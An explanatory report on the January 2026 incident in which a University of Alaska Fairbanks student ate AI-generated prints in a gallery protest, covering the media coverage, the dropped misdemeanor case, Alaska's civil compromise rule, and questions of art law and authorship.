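# The University of Alaska Fairbanks student who ate AI-generated art in protest, January 2026

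## The incident in outline and the background it needs

On 13 January 2026 Graham Granger, an undergraduate at the University of Alaska Fairbanks (UAF), pulled small AI-generated pictures off the wall of the campus art gallery, tore them up and put them in his mouth, swallowing some and spitting out the rest. The pictures were part of a 160-picture installation by Nick Dwyer, a graduate student in the art department, and police estimated that Granger had ruined at least 57 of them. According to the police report, Granger said he did it because the work was AI-generated. University police arrested him for fifth-degree criminal mischief, which in Alaska covers intentional damage of less than $250 to another person's property, and he spent six or seven hours in the Fairbanks Correctional Center. Dwyer later signed an affidavit accepting a $220 payment as a sufficient penalty, and state prosecutors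 dropped the case on 19 February.

Most of what is known about that day comes from a few people in Fairbanks. Lizzy Hahn, a journalism student, noticed a police car outside the fine arts building on her way to a pottery class. She went into the gallery with her teacher and found Dwyer standing there and chewed scraps on the floor. The student newspaper, The Sun Star, ran the first report, Hahn's *Student arrested for eating AI art in UAF gallery protest*, and ARTnews, Futurism and the New York Post soon covered the story too. Hahn told the local public radio station, KUAC, that other outlets had taken her information and photographs, so the number of articles doesn't show how many witnesses there were (*A University of Alaska Fairbanks student is out on bail*, 2026). The fullest interview with Granger is *Meet the Alaska Student Arrested for Eating an AI Art Exhibit* (Warren, 2026), published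 in the national magazine The Nation. Colin Warren is also The Sun Star's editor in chief.

The January dates below come from Hahn's *After devouring AI-generated artwork, UAF student arraigned in court* (2026), and the February dates come from KUAC's *Prosecutors drop case against UAF student about 5 weeks after he ate*.

- **13 January:** Granger damages the installation and university police arrest him.
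- **16 January:** The repaired installation is on the gallery wall again.
- **20 January:** Granger appears in court for his arraignment. The student government, ASUAF, passes a resolution against AI art in the art department.
- **3 February:** Granger's lawyer asks the judge to dismiss the case.
- **19 February:** Prosecutors drop the charge.
- **Late February:** Granger posts his own video of the act on YouTube.

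### The two students

Granger was 19 at his arraignment and 20 by the time the case closed. He was a sophomore in the university's film and performing arts program and, by his own account, a first-time offender. He told Warren that he considers AI "a very valuable tool" but thinks it has no place in the arts, and that he hardly uses it beyond glancing at the summaries above search results. He has also said that he had never met Dwyer and that he objected to AI in art. On the evening of his arraignment, he took questions from the student senators and said he did not "feel much of anything about the action itself" (Wasilewski, 2026, *Recap of January 20 ASUAF Meeting*).

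Dwyer is roughly two decades older. He grew up in California and Oklahoma between 1983 and 2003, and he lists Lego, model military aircraft, MTV and science-fiction films among his early influences. At UAF he was studying ceramics and computer art, and he taught a beginning ceramics class. He says he first used AI in his art around 2017 or 2018, some years before ChatGPT existed, and he had made art without it before then. Hahn told KUAC that Dwyer was "spearheading" the use of AI in art on campus and that she knew few other students who worked that way.

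His earlier pieces combine the two halves of his training, and the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Clay, Code, and Creativity* describes several of them. *AI Girlfriend* pairs a hand-built stoneware sculpture with a picture that an AI system generated from a photograph of it. For *Future's Calling (Phone Quartet)*, he built smartphones out of stoneware and laser-engraved AI-modified images on them. He 3D-printed *Beyond Technique: ChatGPT Cube* in ceramic from AI-generated code, then coloured it by hand. His paper on this work, written with the digital art professor Miho Aoki, won the Best Art Paper Award at a 2024 conference on Asian digital art and design. This record is relevant to any claim that Dwyer only types prompts, but it doesn't show how he made the 160 pictures on the gallery wall.

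Those pictures were Polaroid-like prints under the title *Shadow Searching: ChatGPT Psychosis*. They showed a chatbot, Dwyer and blends of the two. Their subject was "AI psychosis", an informal term, not a diagnosis, for delusions or similar episodes that appear during heavy chatbot use. Dwyer says he had such an episode.

### The exhibition and the degree

The installation hung in a group show by five Master of Fine Arts (MFA) candidates: Sarah Dexter, Dwyer, Amy Edler, Iris Sutton and Matthew Wooller. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' calendar entry, *"This is Not Awful" MFA Art Exhibition* (2026), lists the show as running from 12 to 23 January, free and open to the public on weekdays, with an opening reception on the 16th. Granger therefore walked in on the second day, and Dwyer's work was back in order by the day of the reception.

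An MFA is the graduate degree for practising artists. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *MFA Degree Program Manual* (2017), whose details may have changed since, sets out a three-year course, about two-thirds of it in the studio and the rest in art history or the humanities. It calls the MFA a "terminal degree", meaning that it is normally the highest degree an artist can take. A candidate finishes with a solo exhibition, a public presentation, a written project report and an oral defence. The manual also describes teaching assistantships, in which students work 20 hours a week for the department in return for a tuition waiver and a stipend. Some of these students teach a class of their own.

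The January group show appears not to have been Dwyer's thesis exhibition, though people in Fairbanks sometimes spoke as if it were. Hahn called the work "his MFA exhibit" on the radio. In The Alaska Current's *University of Alaska Fairbanks student arrested after eating AI art* (2026), local artist Addie Willsrud objected that someone could type a prompt, print the result and "get a masters degree for it". But the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *The Art of Looking Within* says that the annual graduate exhibition is not a thesis show. It was written about the 2025 edition, which included four of the same five artists, and nothing suggests that 2026 was different. If it wasn't, Granger damaged work that Dwyer had made during his degree, not the solo exhibition that decides it. Dwyer's loss was still real, but Willsrud's complaint about the degree goes too far.

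Granger has called his act both a protest and performance art. In performance art, the artist's own actions, live or on camera, are the work. The form took its modern shape in the 1960s and 1970s, and performance artists have often used their own bodies, and sometimes their own discomfort, as material.

By that standard, a performing arts undergraduate filming himself eating another man's pictures could fairly be called performance art, whatever else it was. Alyssa Quintyne, a Fairbanks artist and community organiser, thought the act justified but rejected both of Granger's terms. She told The Alaska Current that a protest has goals and demands, and since she could see neither, she called it a "reactionary political statement". That spring Edler, one of the five exhibitors, held her thesis show in the same gallery and included a performance that involved destroying her own work. The Fairbanks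 Chamber's *"Tear Out of Me This Memory" MFA Thesis Exhibition by Amy Edler* (2026) advertised it as moving through "cycles of creation, destruction and what remains".

### How an image generator works

An image generator is an AI system trained on a very large number of existing images to produce pictures from written instructions. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains the training plainly, using language models as its main example, and the same outline applies to image generators.

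The central component is a neural network, a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. The output depends on the input and on the network's parameters, or "weights", which are numbers. The Office gives the function 2x + 5 as a simple example. An input of 3 produces 11, but if the two numbers are changed to make the function 4x + 7, the same input produces 19. A modern network has billions of weights, which are random at first, so its output is meaningless. Developers then run the network on an example, measure how far its output is from the one they wanted, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this with an enormous number of examples, called the "training data".

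For an image generator, the training examples include both pictures and words. *Introducing 4o image generation*, OpenAI's March 2025 announcement of a new image model for ChatGPT, says the company trained the model on online images and text so that it would learn how images relate to language and to one another. Developers want a model to learn patterns it can apply to new requests rather than simply memorise its examples. The finished model is a very long list of numbers, not a stored collection of pictures, but those numbers have their values only because of the pictures used in training. People who defend the tools tend to emphasise the first of these facts, while people who object to them emphasise the second.

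Using the system is much simpler. The user writes an instruction, called a prompt, and gets a picture back. If the picture is wrong or dull, the user can reword the prompt and try again, or upload a picture for the system to transform. Users can repeat this as often as they like before keeping one result and discarding the others. Some people do much more of this than others. Tung Tung Sahur, a cartoon stick that became one of the best-known characters in the "Italian brainrot" family of internet memes, took seven prompts, according to *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026). Alex Renbarger, an MFA student in Nebraska, goes through rounds of prompts, assembles the results into a collage in Photoshop and only then starts to paint, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *MFA Thesis exhibitions continue at Eisentrager-Howard Gallery*.

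When the user doesn't alter the picture afterwards, their work consists almost entirely of wording prompts and choosing among the results. Granger concedes that this is a kind of work but doubts that it compares with what an artist does in response to criticism of a handmade piece. Dwyer used ChatGPT to help make *Shadow Searching*. Neither Hahn's reports nor Warren's article gives his prompts, the number of attempts behind each picture or how he settled on 160, so readers can't tell from them how much wording and choosing he did.

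### Why many artists object, and why some use the tools

By January 2026, artists' most common complaint about AI was about consent. *Addendum* (Schonauer, 2026), a short item in a newsletter for photographers, introduced the Fairbanks story by citing artists' deep concern that technology companies had "hoovered up" their work to feed AI generators. The Copyright Office received more than 10,000 comments when it asked the public about AI and copyright in August 2023, and by May 2025 dozens of lawsuits were pending in the United States. The lawsuits were largely about fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. AI's defenders answer that licensing material on the scale the best systems need is impractical, and that requiring it would hold back the technology.

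The worry about lost work follows from the one about consent, because an illustrator whose pictures were used in training may have to compete with the resulting system for commissions. The Office distinguishes three ways this could hurt artists: buyers might choose the AI product over a particular work, a flood of similar material might dilute the whole market, and artists might lose the fees they could have charged for training. Willsrud and Quintyne also objected to AI's environmental impact. Quintyne was thinking of what a data centre in Fairbanks might do to local electricity and water bills.

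Another doubt is whether someone who types a prompt is the author of the result. Granger holds that the process of making art is often more important than the finished product, and that typing a prompt involves too little of that process. Dwyer himself has expressed a similar doubt. Writing about Artbreeder, an online tool for generating and blending images, he said that other artists' styles were "clearly present" in what came out. When he repeatedly fed his own AI pictures back in, the results felt to him less like his own art than like "a stock photo that contained some of my own DNA". The law had not settled the matter either. In August 2026 the parties to the Tung Tung Sahur dispute were still fighting over who, if anyone, could own the character.

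Dwyer kept using the tools anyway. He found the Artbreeder images "alien and artificial and thus novel", which gives an artist a reason to use them. For the ChatGPT cube, he took only an influence from the AI and did the colouring himself. His art was also about technology, including phone addiction, the pull of the internet and AI's effects on how people feel and think, so he had an obvious reason to use AI in his work.

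Others have come to AI from older methods. The Dutch designer Vera van der Burg trained an image generator on photographs of her own work, copied its pictures in clay, fed the clay pieces back into the model and repeated the process. Dezeen's *Vera van der Burg puts AI and ceramics into "reflective" feedback loop* reports that she wanted to slow AI down. In the mid-1990s, the Canadian artist Paul Freeman was making wall-sized collages on photocopiers by cutting an image into a grid and enlarging each piece. *The Work of Art in the Age of Infinite Production* (Heer, 2026) describes a meeting with Freeman at a Calgary library, when he was dividing and expanding images in much the same way, using software that AI systems had written to his instructions.

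The University of Alaska Fairbanks art department took a similar position the month after the protest. Its *AI & Creative Work Policy* (2026) distinguishes between using AI to avoid thought and effort and the work of artists who examine AI systems and the motives behind them. Dwyer would presumably place *Shadow Searching* in the second category. Willsrud thought the work was ineffective as criticism, and that an artist who wants to show AI is harmful would do better to refuse to use it.

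## What the police report, the photographs and the video show

Granger filmed his protest on his phone, and the video is the best evidence of what he did in the gallery. The journalists who spread the story in January did not have it because university police were holding the phone as evidence. Granger posted the video on YouTube only after prosecutors had dropped the case. Until then, public accounts relied on the police report, Hahn's photographs, one named eyewitness, and what Granger and Dwyer told reporters.

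### Twenty-one minutes in the gallery

The daily crime log of the University of Alaska Fairbanks (2026) lists the incident as case UF26000013, vandalism in the fine arts building on 13 January, between 12:30 and 2:30 p.m. *December, January Bear Trap* (Hahn, 2026), a digest of the log for the student paper, gives only the earlier time. The video runs for about 21 minutes, so the log's two-hour window probably includes some of what happened before or after the act. The log doesn't give the exact time Granger began.

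He told Warren that he had walked a friend to class very early and had about an hour to fill before his own. He wandered around the building and eventually went into the gallery. Almost everything there impressed him, and then he saw Dwyer's pictures.

KUAC has published the fullest description of the video, called "0 Calories". It opens on the 160 small pictures, arranged on the wall in a 32-by-5 rectangle, with two water bottles on the floor. Within a few seconds Granger walks up, yanks a picture from the top left, turns to face the camera and takes his first bite. He keeps tearing pictures from the wall and putting them in his mouth, occasionally drinking from one of the bottles.

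Bystanders become audible in the second half of the video. They ask him questions, and he answers with head shakes and hand gestures while he keeps stuffing pictures into his mouth. KUAC doesn't report the questions, and its description doesn't mention anyone trying to stop him by force. Around this time, scraps of paper fall at his feet more often. In the last 30 seconds, two university police officers arrive and escort him out of the frame.

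Granger controlled the camera and chose what to upload, and the recording doesn't show what he did before it began. Its main content is still hard to doubt, because it ends with an arrest that the police also recorded and agrees with the account of another student, Ali Martinez, who was in the gallery that day. She described Granger taking the pictures down, ripping them up and putting them in his mouth, with a water bottle at his side. She compared it to a hot-dog eating contest, a line several outlets repeated.

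Hahn quotes Martinez as saying that Granger was shoving the pictures in "as much as he could", while Warren's article has "as fast as he could", which makes the scene sound more frantic. If Granger got through 57 pictures in 21 minutes, he averaged one every 22 seconds, a steady pace but not a very fast one. He may have gone faster while Martinez was watching, but neither reporter says when she came in or how long she stayed.

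Hahn arrived too late to see any of it. Warren had messaged the newspaper's staff to ask whether anyone was in the arts building, because a student was protesting in the gallery. Hahn's pottery teacher already knew about it when she asked. Dwyer told them that someone had come in and started chewing up his work. Hahn can therefore vouch for the state of the room and Dwyer's presence there. She told KUAC that Granger had swallowed some bits and spat out others, but she must have learned about the swallowing from other people.

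Her photographs from that day show chewed pieces on the gallery floor and pictures still hanging on the wall. They confirm that the damage was real and that much of the installation survived, but they don't show who did the damage or what the student swallowed. Three days later Warren photographed Dwyer standing beside the repaired work, so anyone who wanted to inspect the damage on the wall had at most three days to do it.

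A later edition of the crime log (University of Alaska Fairbanks, 2026) has a second entry for the fine arts building, a case of criminal mischief in the early hours of 16 January, which police closed by investigation. That was also the day of Warren's photograph and the opening reception. Hahn listed the entry in her digest without linking it to Dwyer or Granger, and there is no good reason to link it to them or to assume a second attack on Dwyer's pictures.

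### What the number 57 measures

Police estimated that at least 57 of the installation's 160 pictures, or about 36%, were ruined. That estimate includes any picture Granger swallowed, tore, bit, or chewed and spat out.

The number is also rough, since the police called it an estimate and "at least" makes it a minimum. Hahn, who first reported it, doesn't explain how the officers reached it. Subtracting the pictures still on the wall from 160 would have given them an almost exact figure for those he took down. Counting the scraps on the floor would have missed whatever he had swallowed. KUAC had the video in February but still gave the police figure instead of its own count.

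Nobody knows how many he swallowed, because the video can't show it and Granger has never given a number. He told Warren that he swallowed some and was mostly spitting the paper out "near the end". The video fits his account, since scraps fall more often in its second half. Granger saw symbolism in spitting, but he also had two conflicting practical concerns. He didn't want to make too much of a mess, and he didn't want to have to spit the paper out in the back of a police car.

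The Sun Star first changed "ruined" to "eaten". The text of Hahn's second report kept the distinction, but one caption said Granger ate around 57 of the images, and another said all 57 were eaten. KUAC used similar wording in a caption, although its article said he ripped almost 60 pictures off the wall and ate only some of them. The Alaska Current then wrote that he "ate at least 57", and Digital Watch's *Alaska student arrested after eating AI-generated art in protest* (2026) also said he ate around 57.

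Some writers replaced the word "ruined". Tangermann, in *Furious Protestor Tears AI-Generated Art Off Wall of Exhibit*, an article for the technology site Futurism, wrote that, according to police, Granger had chewed up at least 57 images. Parent, in *University Student Graham Granger On Trial After AI-Art Appetizer*, wrote that he had regurgitated 57. The Italian art magazine Finestre sull'Arte more accurately kept "ruined" in *US, student eats artwork to protest artificial intelligence*, even though it used automatic translation to produce the English version.

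"Ruined" is more accurate and more useful than "eaten". Dwyer lost the pictures that Granger tore in half and dropped as well as the ones he swallowed, so the police estimate gives a fair idea of the damage, though little indication of how much Granger ate.

### How much of it Granger planned

VICE's *This Guy Got Angry at an AI Art Exhibit* called Granger's act a "spur-of-the-moment chewing", and Tangermann's *Man Explains Why He Shredded Up an AI-Generated Art Exhibit* reported as a revelation that it wasn't premeditated. Both relied on a single exchange in Warren's interview. Warren asked, "So your act wasn't premeditated?" and Granger replied, "No, I didn't know about the exhibit before that day."

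Warren chose the word "premeditated." Granger accepted the description, but the reason he gave concerns only when he learned of the exhibit. He could have truthfully given the same answer even if he had spent half an hour deciding what to do after discovering it.

The video makes it very unlikely that the protest was purely an outburst. Before the first bite, Granger had placed his phone where it could film the whole installation. The water was already on the floor, which suggests that he expected to be chewing for some time. He then walked into the shot and turned to face the lens. He also told Hahn that he had eaten paper on dares before and had learned a method for it, so he had some idea of what to expect.

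The preparations didn't need much time, though. A student waiting between classes would very likely have a phone, and quite possibly a bottle of water. The second bottle is a little harder to explain by habit, but he'd had an hour to get one. The preparations are consistent with someone who saw the pictures, had an idea and spent ten minutes arranging it, but they would look the same if he had come to the building that morning with the idea already in mind.

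The exhibition had opened only the day before the protest, so if Granger first learned of it by seeing it on public view, he had at most a day to plan. He could have heard about it earlier. Hahn reports that the university removed him from "his ceramics class" after the protest and that Dwyer teaches a beginning ceramics class, but she doesn't establish that it was the same one. Granger told KUAC that he had never met Dwyer.

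He had objected to AI before the exhibition. He told the student senators that he had dropped a scriptwriting class the previous autumn, about two and a half weeks into the semester, because the professor was so keen for students to use AI. This helps explain why he reacted so strongly to Dwyer's pictures, but it isn't evidence that he had been looking for an artwork to destroy.

After the case was dismissed, Granger told KUAC that he had planned to use the video as a performance piece, hoping to keep people talking about AI in art. His remarks leave it unclear when he formed that plan. He might have done so before he entered the gallery, while he was propping up the phone, or in the weeks afterwards. He also said that the dismissal had let him speak more freely, which is a reason for some caution about the earlier interview, given on the day of his arraignment, when he still faced a possible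 jail sentence and had little to gain by describing a plan. However, he was candid with Warren about things that did not help him in court, admitting the act and saying that he expected a fine and had no regrets.

He probably decided in the gallery, or during his hour in the building, and then prepared deliberately for a few minutes, though he may have decided earlier. The friend he had walked to class or messages on the phone might have helped establish when he decided, but the case ended before any trial where such evidence could have been presented.

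### How the story changed in the retelling

Most of the coverage is based on two pieces, Hahn's first report and Warren's interview. Tangermann's first article relied on The Sun Star, and his second relied heavily on The Nation. VICE and The Alaska Current drew on both. The Alaska Current also interviewed two Fairbanks artists, but neither Granger nor Dwyer replied to its requests for comment. NDTV's *US Man Eats Another Student's AI Artwork In Protest, Detained By Police* took some details from the New York Post and others from the student paper.

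KUAC's *UAF student makes first court appearance after eating AI-generated artwork* (2026) is a version of Hahn's own court report, and the station labelled it as such, so it doesn't independently confirm what Martinez saw. The two main sources also overlap, since Warren is Hahn's editor and contributed reporting to her court report. KUAC's February story is more valuable because it adds the video, a new interview with Granger and a statement from the district attorney.

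Because there are so few original sources, mistakes in later accounts are easy to trace. In *Art Student Arrested for Eating Another Student's AI-Generated Work*, an item for the paranormal radio show Coast to Coast AM, Binnall wrote that the protest took place "last Thursday" and that Granger ate around 60 of the installation's 150 pictures. The protest was on a Tuesday, and the installation had 160 pictures. HENI (2026), an art publisher's news page, credited the estimate of 57 to the newspaper, but it came from the police.

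Parent's article in the Augsburg Echo contained larger errors. It reported that Granger's trial took place on 20 January, but that hearing was his arraignment, at which a court formally presents the charge. His trial was due in the week of 16 March, and prosecutors dropped the case before then. Parent also placed the student senators on a "school board", although Wasilewski had made clear that they belonged to ASUAF. She attributed Granger's line about AI chewing up and spitting out other people's art to his statement to the police, but he said it to the student journalists. The motive Hahn reported from the police file was simply that the work was AI-generated.

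Some changes altered the tone more than the facts. NDTV reported that officers described an "anti-AI crusade", but the police wording Hahn quoted was "a reported protest". Digital Watch wrote that Dwyer had dropped the charges "in favour of the state pursuing the case", which suggested he wanted the prosecution to go ahead without him. Warren had reported only that Dwyer changed his mind and that the state was continuing the case.

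The worst distortion concerns Granger's own words. The A.V. Club's *Read this* said he hadn't swallowed any of the art because that would have spoiled the satire, then referred readers to the interview in which he says he swallowed some. It also cut off one of his quotations after he said Dwyer's work has "zero substance". In the interview, he immediately corrected himself: "Not zero substance; I mean it's a very personal work, right?" He returned to the idea of missing substance a month later, when he explained the title of his video, but readers of the shortened quotation couldn't tell that he had reconsidered the claim mid-answer in January.

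## The criminal case, the $220 settlement and the law on destroyed art

The criminal case against Granger lasted 37 days and never went to trial. He told Warren that after his arrest he had expected to be in jail "for a day or two" and was surprised to get out the same day.

On 20 January Granger went to the Rabinowitz Courthouse in Fairbanks for his arraignment. According to Hahn, Judge Risa Leonard barred him from entering the gallery or contacting Dwyer. Christopher Lough, a public defender, represented him. The court set a pre-trial conference for 5 March and a trial for the week of 16 March. A conviction could have brought up to 90 days in jail, a $2,000 fine and 25 hours of community work. When Warren asked whether he had regrets "now that you have a criminal record", Granger said he didn't regret having one. At the time he had been arrested and had a charge pending, but he was never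 convicted.

Separately, the university's Office of Rights, Compliance and Accountability told Granger at a meeting that he had to pay Dwyer $220 and would lose his place in his ceramics class. Hahn reported this before the end of January, while the criminal case was still at an early stage.

On 3 February the defence filed a motion to dismiss the charge. By then Dwyer had signed an affidavit saying that a $220 payment from Granger was a sufficient penalty. The judge still hadn't ruled on 19 February, when the Fairbanks District Attorney's Office dismissed the single count itself, making the motion moot. Joe Dallaire, the district attorney, told KUAC that his office had talked with Dwyer several times about how he wanted to proceed. Dallaire also mentioned the motion and the affidavit, and called victims' input "critical" to such decisions.

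The $220 in the university's decision and the $220 in the affidavit are very probably the same money. The amount, payer and recipient all match, and the university seems to have set its figure first. Two separate payments would have given Dwyer $440, but neither Hahn nor KUAC mentions that total. If there was only one payment, "settlement" is slightly inaccurate, because the two students wouldn't have negotiated the amount. University staff would have set it, and Dwyer would have told the court that he was content with it. Neither outlet explains how the staff arrived at $220.

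### Why Dwyer could not drop the charge

In January several outlets reported that Dwyer had dropped the charges. One of them, the Alaska Current, added that the state was proceeding anyway, but the state could not have proceeded if the charges had been dropped.

The confusion comes from the everyday phrase "pressing charges". A victim can report a crime, ask for a prosecution and give evidence, but the state brings the case and only the state can withdraw it. Dwyer at first wanted Granger prosecuted. Hahn described his change of mind in her radio interview, which Alaska Public Media's *A UAF student is out on bail after tearing up and eating* (2026) also carried. She said he had begun to press charges, but by the next day things had cooled down, and after talking to some of the art professors he decided it might not be the best idea. Granger was still arraigned the following week.

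Dwyer's wishes did eventually affect the case. The prosecutors kept it open for about a month after he changed his mind, then closed it 16 days after the defence filed its motion. Dallaire's statement doesn't give one decisive reason, but the affidavit probably mattered more than anything Dwyer had said in January because it was sworn, came with money, and relied on an Alaska law that allows a judge to end a case like this one.

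### The offence and the civil compromise rule

FindLaw's *Criminal mischief in the fifth degree* (2025) gives the full text of Alaska's law on the offence. The part that fits Granger applies to a person who intentionally damages someone else's property, causing less than $250 in damage, with no right to do so and no reasonable ground for believing he has one. Another part covers people who tamper with property, either recklessly or in order to cause substantial inconvenience, and requires no dollar figure. The offence is a class B misdemeanor.

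Prosecutors would have had little trouble proving any of this, since Granger had filmed himself and told the police why he did it. His motive was not a defence, because the law has no exception for protest or performance. Even a sincere belief that the pictures were made from other artists' stolen work wouldn't have given him reasonable grounds to think he had a right to eat Dwyer's prints. Whether AI companies may train on artists' pictures without permission is a question for separate lawsuits between the artists and the companies.

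Civil compromise, the procedure Dwyer's affidavit invoked, gave him a way to end the criminal case. In most criminal cases, a settlement between victim and defendant has no effect on the prosecution, but Alaska allows an exception for misdemeanors in which the victim could also sue. Dwyer could have sued for the cost of his ruined prints, so the case qualified.

FindLaw's *Authority to compromise misdemeanors for which victim has civil action* (2025) lists the crimes that people can't settle this way:

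- crimes by or against a police officer, judge or magistrate on duty
- crimes committed "riotously"
- crimes committed with intent to commit a felony
- crimes committed "larcenously", which roughly means by stealing
- crimes against a current or former spouse or live-in partner, a close relative or another member of the household.

None of these fits a man who acted alone and chewed up a stranger's pictures. A determined prosecutor might have argued that swallowing someone's property is a way of taking it, but Granger plainly wanted to destroy the pictures, not keep them.

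The next section of the code, reproduced in Touch N' Go's *Acknowledgment of Satisfaction By Injured Party* (2024), sets out the procedure. Before trial, the victim acknowledges in writing to the court that he has received satisfaction for the injury. Once someone has paid the court's costs, the judge may dismiss the prosecution but doesn't have to. A dismissal bars any later prosecution for the same crime. The heading of the section after that, as listed in Justia's *Compromise and Satisfaction* (2025), prohibits compromise "by other means", so two people can't end a criminal case just by agreeing between themselves.

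Governor Steve Cowper gave the rule's history in a 1987 letter to the speaker of the Alaska House, preserved in the Alaska Legislature's *Committee Bill Files*. Alaska adopted it in 1900, following a New York law of 1813, apparently on the theory that some small crimes are really private quarrels and that the public is better off if the parties make peace out of court. By 1987 New York had repealed its version, and only about 15 states still had one. Cowper wrote because violent men were using the rule to escape prosecution cheaply. In *State v. Nelles* (1986), the Alaska Court of Appeals had upheld a Fairbanks judge's dismissal of charges against a man who punched his girlfriend in the face, leaving her needing stitches. A memo from the Municipality of Anchorage in the same file describes the usual settlement as one dollar and a promise not to hit the woman again. Legislators added the family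 and household exceptions in the Alaska Legislature's *An Act Relating to the authority to compromise certain misdemeanors* (1988).

Granger's case is much closer to what the rule was meant for. The damage was small, Dwyer could put a price on it, and the two men didn't live together or depend on each other. Still, Dwyer faced some outside pressure, if only from professors in the department where he studied and taught. Hahn says Dwyer talked to them before changing his mind, but doesn't say what they told him.

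The court never formally granted a civil compromise. Prosecutors dismissed the charge first, so the judge made no order and the statutory bar on a second prosecution never took effect. KUAC doesn't report whether the dismissal left prosecutors free to file the charge again, but they have shown no sign of wanting to.

### What 57 pictures were worth

Alaska grades this kind of damage by its cost, so the charge depended on a dollar figure, which nobody has explained. WomensLaw's *Criminal mischief in the fourth degree* gives the range for the next offence up as at least $250 but less than $750. According to WomensLaw's *Criminal mischief in the third degree* (2025), damage of $750 or more is a felony. The table divides each amount by the 57 pictures in the police estimate.

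| Total damage | Per picture, for 57 | Offence | Class | Open to civil compromise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $220 | about $3.86 | Fifth degree | B misdemeanor | Yes |
| $250 | about $4.39 | Fourth degree | A misdemeanor | Yes |
| $750 | about $13.16 | Third degree | C felony | No |

If $220 was a fair measure of the damage, each picture Granger destroyed was worth about $3.86. The damage would have reached the $250 threshold for a more serious misdemeanor if each picture had been worth 53 cents more, or if he had destroyed eight more at the same rate. Destroying all 160 pictures would have caused about $618 in damage, which is still below the threshold for a felony.

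It's uncertain whether the $220 was a measure of the damage. Police chose the fifth-degree charge on the day of the arrest, before anyone is known to have mentioned $220, so they must have made their own rough judgment of the damage. The university may have been repaying Dwyer for paper and ink, or for his time, or it may have picked a sum that seemed fair. Because the police count of the pictures was a minimum, the true figure per picture may have been a little lower. For 64 pictures, for instance, it would have been about $3.44.

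The method of valuing the pictures could have mattered more than how many were destroyed. The statute refers to damage "in an amount" without saying how to calculate it. If the $220 covered only materials, adding $30 for the time Dwyer spent putting the wall back together would have raised the charge to the fourth degree. If he had been selling the pictures for $15 each, the 57 would have come to $855, and if a court had accepted the sale price as the measure, Granger would have faced a felony, with no civil compromise available. There is no report that Dwyer had priced the pictures, and no court had to choose a method.

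Prosecutors in another Alaska town had faced the same problem ten years earlier. Every September volunteers in Homer, on the state's southern coast, build a huge basket on the beach, fill it with notes and mementoes for people they have lost, and burn it at sundown. Homer News' *Burning basket vandal pleads guilty* (2015) reports that an 18-year-old attacked the 2015 basket twice. On the first night he set it on fire by shooting flares into it, but a bystander put the fire out and the artists repaired the damage. The next night he tied the basket to his truck with a tow line and drove off, tearing it to pieces. Volunteers rebuilt it that day in time for the planned burning.

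He too faced a charge of fifth-degree criminal mischief, which according to the newspaper had a limit of $50 at the time. Mavis Muller, the artist who led the project, told the court that the art was worth more than that. The prosecutor, Nicholas Torres, called the value of the basket "priceless", but said the cost of the materials was also a factor.

Torres had described the problem accurately. What people lose when someone wrecks a memorial has no market price, but a court needs one, and the cost of materials is the easiest to calculate. That method undervalues art made from cheap things, whether the artist wove it on a beach or printed it on small pieces of paper. In both cases the artist repaired the work within days, which also helped the defendant by making the damage look less costly.

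The outcome in Homer was harsher. The young man pleaded guilty at his arraignment, and the judge gave him a year's probation and 80 hours of community work. He also had to write Muller a letter of apology and pay her an amount she would set. If he kept out of trouble, he could apply to have the conviction removed from his record. Granger paid $220, lost his place in a class and has no conviction. He had destroyed about a third of one student's installation, once, in daylight, and he never denied it. The man in Homer had come back on a second night to finish destroying a work that dozens of volunteers had built. The biggest difference may be that Muller complained the charge was too lax, while Dwyer signed a paper to help end the case.

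### Whether it mattered that AI made the pictures

The law behind the criminal charge protects property, and Dwyer's prints were his property like any of his other belongings. A prosecutor wouldn't have needed to show that they were art, that they were good, or that Dwyer was their author.

The use of AI could have affected the charge only through the price of the work. If Dwyer had kept the image files, he could replace a ruined print for the cost of printing it, but a ruined drawing cannot be replaced. A protester who tore up 57 handmade drawings would therefore probably have risked a more serious charge. This is awkward for Granger's argument, although it worked in his favor. He considered the pictures worth less than the other work in the gallery, and a lower value meant less legal risk for him.

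The use of AI could have decided a lawsuit under the federal law on destroyed art, which is separate from the criminal case. The Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990 (VARA) gives artists two rights over the physical works they make, even after they sell them. In the text published by the US Government Publishing Office, an artist can object to an intentional mutilation of a work that would harm the artist's "honor or reputation", and to the destruction of a work of "recognized stature". An artist can sue over a violation, but it is not grounds for an arrest. No one has reported such a claim by Dwyer, and he would have faced problems at nearly every step.

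Dwyer would first have had to show that VARA covered his pictures. The law protects paintings, drawings, prints, sculptures and photographs made for exhibition. A print qualifies if it is the only copy, or if it belongs to an edition of no more than 200 that the artist has signed and numbered. A photograph needs the artist's signature even when there is only one copy. Dwyer's Polaroid-like pictures look like photographs but are probably closer to prints, since no camera took them. The reports don't mention signatures or numbers. The 160 pictures together don't make an edition either, because an edition consists of copies of the same image. His best argument would have been that each picture was a unique print. Granger's lawyer would then have asked whether Dwyer had reprinted the same images to repair the wall. Reprints might not have changed the legal status of the pictures Granger chewed,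 but they would have weakened the claim that each was unique.

A court would also have had to decide whether the installation was one work or 160. If it was one work, Granger had mutilated it, and Dwyer would have needed to show harm to his honour or reputation. That would have been difficult, because the damage was visible for three days at most and anyone who heard about it also heard that another student had done it. Some people thought less of Dwyer after the news spread, but at least one of them, Willsrud, objected to his use of AI, not to the state of his wall. Dwyer could still have argued that the protest exposed his work to ridicule around the world, which is at least the kind of injury the law addresses.

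If each picture was a separate work, Granger had destroyed at least some of them, and Dwyer would have needed to show that those pictures had recognized stature. Courts generally look for evidence that art experts, other artists or some relevant community already regarded the work as good or important. These pictures had been on public view for a day. They became famous because Granger ate them, which would be a strange basis for a claim against him. Dwyer had won a prize, but it was for a paper about his ceramics.

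### Who counts as the author

Even if all of that had been settled in his favour, Dwyer would still have had to be the author of the pictures. VARA gives its rights to a work's author and excludes anything copyright can't protect, and American copyright law requires a human author.

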